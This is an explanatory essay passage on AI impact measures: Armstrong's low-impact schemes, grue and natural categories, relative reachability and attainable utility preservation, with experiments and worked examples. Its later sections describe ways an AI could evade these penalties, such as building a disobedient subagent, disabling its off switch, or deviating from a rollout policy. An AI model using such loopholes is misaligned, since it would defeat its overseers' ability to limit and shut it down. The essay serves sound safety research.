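One approach was to trust that the good behaviour would carry over. Armstrong imagines a vice-president who would start a nuclear war on taking office. An AI with a rule to overthrow him if he becomes president is safe whether or not the president dies. But if the president is certain to die on 1 April, an AI with a rule to launch a coup on 2 April would do the same thing. Designers who know only that the AI behaves well after the death can't tell which rule it has. If the president lives, the second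 AI overthrows a peaceful government.

Another repair was to make the AI assume that the president died, whatever the evidence. It would have to believe that a conspiracy was hiding the death, and each failure to uncover the conspirators would convince it that they were more powerful. Faced with evidence that nobody could fake, it would start to doubt the laws of physics. Its behaviour might suit the world it believed in but not the real one. Changing the AI's score instead of its beliefs doesn't help, because both methods lead to the same choices. The original scheme therefore needs Alice's sealed box.

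Designers might also stop the AI from basing its decisions on the president's death. It could use only facts such as whether the country has a warmongering president or whether a nuclear war has begun. But one possible decision is to build a second AI that finds out whether the president died and does one thing if so and another if not. The first AI can make that decision without knowing anything about the president, so it obeys the restriction while the subagent doesn't. This is Alice's robot again. (Attainable utility preservation has its own trouble with subagents.)

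### Grue

Restricting what the AI cares about is no easier than restricting what it bases decisions on. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a concept that means "nothing happens" if Bob is off and "a nuclear war starts" if he is on. This concept describes low impact well as long as Bob is off, but a robot that used it with Bob on would be disastrous.

The concept looks contrived, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes contrived concepts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated why with the word "grue". An object is grue if someone has observed it before now and it is green, or if nobody has observed it before now and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so past observations seem to fit the prediction that the next one will be blue just as well as the prediction that it will be green.

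The objection that grue's definition joins two unrelated conditions applies equally to green if we introduce a matching word, "bleen", for objects that are blue if observed before now and green otherwise. As the university notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* point out, something is green if it is grue and observed before now, or bleen and not observed before now.

In his post *green emeralds grue diamonds*, Armstrong makes the switch between colours depend on the time of day. He imagines a planet with several green suns that are always visible and a blue sun that rises and sets. Diamonds there look green when only the green suns are up and blue when the blue sun is up, so they are grue, and the inhabitants find the word useful. They can identify a grue object by testing its hardness, without checking its colour or the time.

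On Earth, people can learn an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, and can learn the time from a clock without seeing the object. They can't normally find out whether an object is "currently grue" without learning both its colour and the time. Armstrong concludes that whether a category is natural depends on the evidence people expect to find.

He turns this idea into a test in *grue bleen and natural categories*. Let B mean that Bob is on, and let Z be the category under test. After each possible piece of evidence, the AI calculates

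P(B and Z) · P(not B and not Z) / [P(B and not Z) · P(not B and Z)]

If Z is natural, this ratio stays the same whatever the evidence is. Z can still depend on B, as long as the evidence doesn't change the strength of the link. Armstrong measures how much the logarithm of the ratio varies.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Bob is on and, independently, a 10% chance of war. If Z is "war", the ratio is 1 and stays at 1 after news that raises the chance of war to 50%, so the category passes. Now let Z be "war if Bob is on, peace if Bob is off". The ratio is 1/81 before the news and 1 after it, so the category fails.

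In practice, the ratio can change even for an ordinary colour. Somebody might write a note saying that either an object is green and the sun hasn't set, or neither is true, and the ratio would then change for any reader who gave the note some credence. Armstrong therefore requires only that the variation be low, and admits he has no principled way to say how low. A category that was almost always natural but occasionally contrived could still meet this requirement, so he also requires that it not contain a more natural category. He was unsure whether his definition of this second requirement worked.

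The AI might also change which categories are natural. Armstrong describes a powerful AI that hides everything in boxes, smashes the clocks and installs bleen detectors everywhere. It would then be easy to learn that something was currently bleen and hard to learn that it was blue.

### The factor of 100

In 2015, Armstrong used natural categories to redesign the asteroid defence. Alice and Bob each write the goals of a robot instead of outputting coordinates. Each robot moves around, sees things and physically aims the laser along one axis. Alice's robot must aim correctly and have a low impact, judged with Bob off, and Alice can define its goals only in terms of natural categories. Switching Bob on must not change the probability of any permitted category, or combination of categories, by more than a factor of 100.

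The limit exists because designers can't check how the robot would behave in every strange case. They can expect it to behave well in situations that are reasonably likely with Bob off. If switching Bob on made a very rare situation common, designers could no longer rely much on that expectation.

Armstrong also made the asteroid less certain to hit and the laser less certain to work, so that correct aim reduces the odds of a strike by a factor of only about 10. "The asteroid hits the Earth" is therefore a permitted category. "Another robot is aiming the laser" is not permitted, because it is almost impossible when Bob is off and almost certain when he is on. Alice's robot can see Bob's robot at work, but its goals give it no reason to change its behaviour, so both robots keep aiming.

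A commenter objected that this was contradictory, because a robot that has to decide the same way regardless of whether Bob is on or off can't treat correct aim as harmless on the grounds that he is off. Armstrong agreed that aiming correctly and having a low impact conflict when Bob is on, and said his construction was an attempt to extend both to that case anyway. He and Levinstein recognise the same risk in their paper, where they note that a robot that learns "low impact" with Bob off might extend it to include not aiming the laser.

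The limit of 100 allows the rescue, but Armstrong conceded that it would also allow a hundredfold rise in the risk of nuclear war, for example from one in a thousand to one in ten. He then suggested a lower limit of about 2. That would also rule out a tenfold drop in the odds of an asteroid strike, so he had to exempt the announced deflection.

This is the earlier exemption for announced success, which now serves the purpose that the natural categories were meant to serve. Without it, a limit that allows a tenfold improvement also allows a tenfold deterioration, because a ratio doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Even a limit of 2 would let the risk of nuclear war double.

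Armstrong expected some failures to be mild. Alice might find no robot that met all the conditions and do nothing, or she might get around the attempt to increase her impact and achieve little. But if a contrived category got past the tests, the robot's behaviour with Bob on would be undefined. Armstrong thought this could be dangerous even though nothing would push the robot towards harm. He wrote that he was not sure the idea was sound.

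Armstrong's later work takes up the same question under the name "concept extrapolation". In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described this as extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. He thought that experiments would do more than theory to settle how far an AI can safely do this with human values.

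## Whether relative reachability and attainable utility escape the dilemma

Armstrong's schemes measure changes to the world but exempt the change people want. Two later measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, instead track what the AI could still bring about after it acts. Disasters tend to close off possibilities that rescues would keep open, so a penalty on lost possibilities might fall mainly on disasters, even if nobody has told the AI which outcome people prefer.

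### Relative reachability

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna and her colleagues start by measuring how easily an AI can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y. The reachability R(x; y) is 1 if the AI is already in y, and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, it shrinks by a fixed factor for each step. With a factor of 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95.

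The measure then compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state y, and |S| is the number of states. Each term is how much harder y is to reach than it would have been in the baseline. If y is easier to reach, the term is zero, so new options don't offset the penalty for lost ones. At each step, the AI's score is its reward minus a weight times d.

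The main experiment used a small grid in which a box blocks the AI's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. Neither push can be exactly undone, because the AI ends up on the other side of the box. The AI earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one for each move. The researchers trained it for 10,000 episodes under each penalty, tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored pushing the box into the corner as 0 and taking the longer route as 1. An AI with no penalty scored 0. So did an AI with a simpler penalty, which depended only on whether the baseline state was still reachable and so was at its maximum after either push. With relative reachability, the AI scored close to 1.

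This shows that the measure can distinguish a small irreversible change from a larger one in a world small enough for a computer to compare every pair of states. The researchers rely on the penalty's weight to allow changes that people want. An omelette requires broken eggs, so the reward for making one must outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

### Two ways of doing nothing

The formula doesn't specify which baseline state to use. An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the AI had done nothing from the start. With this baseline, the AI in the earlier vase experiment put the vase back on the conveyor belt, because it would otherwise have been penalized at every step for the vase being intact.

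A stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the AI had skipped only its latest action. When the AI takes the vase off the belt, it is penalized once, when it collects the reward. At the next step, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so the AI has nothing to gain by putting it back.

However, this baseline can miss an effect that takes several steps. Suppose the AI puts a vase on the belt, and the vase falls off and breaks two steps later. Right after the AI acts, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, the vase is already on the belt in the baseline too, so it also breaks there. The AI therefore receives no penalty for the broken vase at any step.

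The researchers' remedy is to compare two imagined futures, called inaction rollouts. In one, the AI does nothing from the current state onwards. In the other, it does nothing from the baseline state onwards. The vase breaks only in the first, so the AI is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

Even with rollouts, doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If an AI is driving along a winding road and stops steering, the car crashes. The AI then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

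### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the AI a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is how well the AI could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty is

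Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the AI's score is

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the main goal and λ is the weight. Dividing by the sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units in which the auxiliary goals happen to be measured.

The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people really want. Breaking expensive factory equipment makes it harder to produce many kinds of goods, so an AI that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one after its designers correct its instructions.

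Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains as well as losses, because Turner and colleagues wanted people to be able to switch the AI off. An AI that expects a shutdown can do more if it disables the off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

The AUP experiments used five grid worlds, each with a side effect to avoid. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, λ was 0.67, and the AI trained for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each. A version with a model of the world used nine-step rollouts.

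| | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping a person | Leaves off switch alone | Leaves vase rescued | Leaves moving pallet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests because it was run with the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with AUP's settings. It is more surprising that random goals worked at all, and five of them were enough in the crate world.

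The experiment also contains a small version of Armstrong's dilemma. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the AI could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty divided by the sum was therefore 1, and finishing the task scored 1 − λ, so the AI never finished when λ was above 1.

### The asteroid under each measure

Neither paper discusses an asteroid, so the results below come from applying the papers' definitions to an example with invented numbers. The example world has 100 possible states, 90 with the Earth intact and 10 with it devastated. After an asteroid strike, only the 10 devastated states are reachable. The calculation leaves out how long it takes to reach a state, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table uses the inaction baseline, with the comparison made after the asteroid was due to hit.

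| What the AI does | States reachable in the baseline | States reachable after the AI acts | Penalty on losses only | Penalty on gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects the asteroid | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Devastates the Earth when there is no asteroid | 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wipes out a disease for good | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unlike the coarse-facts measure, relative reachability separates the rescue from the devastation. It penalises only losses of reachability, so the rescue gets no penalty and the devastation gets a large one.

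The zero penalty depends on how the designers describe the world. If "devastated" can mean devastated by anything, the 10 bad states are still reachable after the rescue, because a war could bring them about. If the description specifies that an asteroid made the crater, the AI has made those 10 states permanently unreachable, and the penalty for the rescue is 0.1.

The disease is a harder case. Half the states in the example include it, and the AI is penalized for making them unreachable even though nobody wants to keep them available. Krakovna and her colleagues suggest weighting each state, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. The penalty for the cure would then be small, but it would depend on human values again.

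Penalising only losses also has a drawback, because an AI that takes control of the power grid and keeps every option open receives no penalty. In the off-switch world, Krakovna and her colleagues found that an AI penalised only for losses disabled the switch when they used the inaction baseline. Penalising gains as well prevented this, but they noted that it can also hinder desirable change. In the table, it raises the penalty for the rescue from 0 to 0.9.

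AUP normally penalises both increases and decreases in what the AI can achieve, so whether it deflects the asteroid depends on what would happen to the AI. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, and the asteroid would destroy the AI along with everything else. If the AI does nothing, it can achieve 2 units of the goal before the impact. If it deflects the asteroid, it can achieve 10. The difference of 8 is divided by 2 to give a penalty of 4. With λ at 0.67, the AI loses about 2.7 points for a rescue that earns 1, so it lets the asteroid hit.

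Now suppose the AI is somewhere the asteroid can't affect, and can achieve 10 units whether or not the asteroid hits the Earth. The penalty is then zero, so the AI saves the Earth. Operators could get the same result by arranging to switch the AI off before the impact date whatever happens, since it could then achieve nothing after that date. But this would also remove the penalty for any harm that began after the shutdown, much like the Ponzi scheme that comes to light only if the asteroid misses.

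Without rollouts, even the endangered AI might save the Earth. The value of doing nothing now is calculated as if the AI will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step onwards, when it could still deflect the asteroid, so deflecting it one step earlier changes very little. Turner and colleagues describe the same gap for the off switch, using an example where the only auxiliary goal is staying on. With the discount factor of 0.996 from their experiments, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, so the penalty is 1 instead of about 250. Rollouts close the gap for both the off switch and the rescue.

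### Is power the right thing to penalise?

Turner's case for AUP is that an AI would cause a catastrophe mainly by gaining power. Control over resources helps with almost any goal, so an AI with a badly specified goal has reason to seek it. Turner called this the catastrophic convergence conjecture and gave it a 70% chance of being true. If he is right, designers can penalise gains in power without penalising other changes. An AI can work out two coordinates for a laser without becoming more powerful, however much the coordinates matter to everyone else.

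For very capable AIs, he proposed penalising the AI for becoming better able to pursue its own main goal. He argued that if causing a catastrophe required, for example, ten times as much extra power as a reasonable plan, operators could safely lower the penalty step by step.

A tenfold gap does make the weight much easier to set. Suppose a modest plan earns 0.6 and gains 0.05 units of power, while a drastic plan earns 1 and gains 0.5. The modest plan beats doing nothing once the weight falls below 12, and the drastic plan doesn't beat the modest one until the weight falls below about 0.9. The modest plan is the best option anywhere between those two weights, and operators would have to be very careless to skip that range.

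Moving from a penalty on impact to one on power answers Armstrong's dilemma only if the intended work requires much less power than the terrible outcomes do. A wrong coordinate that aimed the laser at a city might not make the AI any more powerful. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned the idea more generally. He wants AIs that help people negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage rapid change, and he expects failure to look more like a gradual loss of control than a sudden disaster. He asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the intended ones, which is Armstrong's dilemma again.

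Turner suggested, with low confidence, that an impact measure might be limited to two of three properties: allowing large effects, needing no fixed description of the world, and assuming little about human values. He thought AUP could produce small good effects without a fixed description or many assumptions about values. He also saw a way for an AI to have large good effects and avoid catastrophe if its designers supplied a description of the world. Another participant doubted this because he couldn't see how to separate acceptable failures from unacceptable ones without inferring what people value. The asteroid example fits Turner's suggestion fairly well, since relative reachability allows the rescue but the penalty for it depends on which states the designers count as the same.

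### The subagent that AUP misses

When Turner first proposed AUP, he argued that an AI creating a powerful successor would count as roughly the same impact as the AI becoming powerful itself. Armstrong showed in 2020 that this was wrong. His simplest example, in a post titled *Appendix*, is a grid world with a long corridor and a blue button at the far end. The AI's main goal is to have the button pressed. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

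The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which the AI can do only by teleporting. The AI's distance from a teleporter therefore determines how well it could achieve this goal.

1. The AI starts two moves from a teleporter. Moving closer would raise its attainable utility and moving away would lower it. With a heavy penalty it stays exactly two moves away and zigzags down the corridor. So far, AUP works.
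2. Now suppose there are robot parts beside the AI. It builds a second robot, a subagent, to press the blue button. While building, the AI remains two moves from a teleporter, and its own fastest route to the red button is unchanged. It pays nothing.
3. The AI then does nothing forever. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing is the standard of comparison, so the penalty is zero.
4. The subagent walks into a teleporter, becomes powerful and teleports to the blue button.

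The AI prefers this plan whenever walking would take at least three turns longer than building. If the AI itself had to be on the button, the subagent could cripple it and carry it there.

The penalty depends on what the AI could do, so it doesn't cover what the subagent can do. The robot in Armstrong's 2015 objection used a hidden condition, and the backup problem needed a second AI that would step in, but this problem only requires the subagent to be separate from the AI.

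Rollouts don't reliably prevent this. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong considers rollouts in which the AI follows some fixed policy. The AI can program the subagent to preserve the AI's abilities if the AI follows that policy and to act freely otherwise, and then deviate from the policy. This fails if the policy is to do nothing, because the AI really does nothing too. The comparison then works like an inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists.

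Armstrong's results for the two baselines are:

| Type of penalty | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't refer to the AI itself | Subagent defeats it | Holds |
| Penalises the AI for having too little power | Subagent defeats it | Holds |
| Penalises the AI for having too much power | Subagent defeats it | Subagent mostly defeats it |

The second row holds because a subagent makes up for the AI's loss of power only if the AI can still use the subagent. In one example, the AI must give its own legs to the subagent and can no longer reach the red button. The AI is penalized for this loss unless the subagent would go to the button when the AI told it to.

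In the third row, control has the opposite effect. If the AI could order the subagent to the red button, the subagent's position would count towards the AI's power. The AI avoids the penalty by building a subagent that won't obey it, which should worry the people who built the AI. The penalty still restricts the subagent from pressing the red button, because that would change what the AI could still achieve, but it no longer restricts the subagent from becoming able to press it.

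Full AUP penalises both gains and losses, so a subagent would have to satisfy several conditions at once. Armstrong hasn't proved that this is always possible, but he expects a capable AI to manage it, since he found ways to do it himself in simple cases.

He concludes that under the inaction baseline, subagents mostly defeat AUP but not relative reachability. This counts only a little in favour of relative reachability. A penalty on losses alone never limited the AI's power, so a subagent has no limit to remove. The inaction baseline also encourages offsetting, although Krakovna and her colleagues found that the AI left the rescued vase alone when the measure ignored travel time and counted only losses. That version passes the vase test, the subagent test and, on a coarse enough description of the world, the asteroid test. But it still penalises ending a disease, and it let the AI disable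 its off switch.

Turner welcomed Armstrong's argument and called the question it raised "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He thought it should be possible to define an AI's own power cleanly, and that the problem came from the formula's design rather than from the difficulty of specifying human values.

Penalising the AI for whatever its subagents could do would require a definition of a subagent. Armstrong points out that the AI could use a rolling boulder instead of a robot, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have done if it had wanted something else. One commenter considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but the formula cannot distinguish a subagent from a person, so this would give the AI a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

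### Later uses of AUP

In more recent work, Overman and Bayati keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models. In their coding tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that had been deliberately misaligned. The penalty still counts differences in both directions, so an action that the overseers rate far above doing nothing is penalized as much as one they rate equally far below it. A rescue would therefore be heavily penalized at first, unless a series of harmless steps had already lowered the penalty's weight.

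Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an extension of AUP as one of several separate scores, alongside others for deferring to people and keeping the off switch available. To deal with subagents, it also requires anything the AI builds to obey shutdown commands. Nayebi proves that the chance of breaking any of the safety conditions stays bounded over time, even for an AI that copies itself, if the AI has learned each score accurately and plans nearly optimally. The protection against subagents comes from the extra requirement, so AUP's own blind spot remains. Nayebi says the main remaining difficulty is learning the scores accurately.

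In a note later added to his original proposal, Turner warns against treating a reward function as the goal of the AI trained on it. Rewards change what a network learns, but the network may end up pursuing a different goal. An AI trained with an AUP penalty might therefore behave cautiously in training without having any lasting aim to keep its power low.
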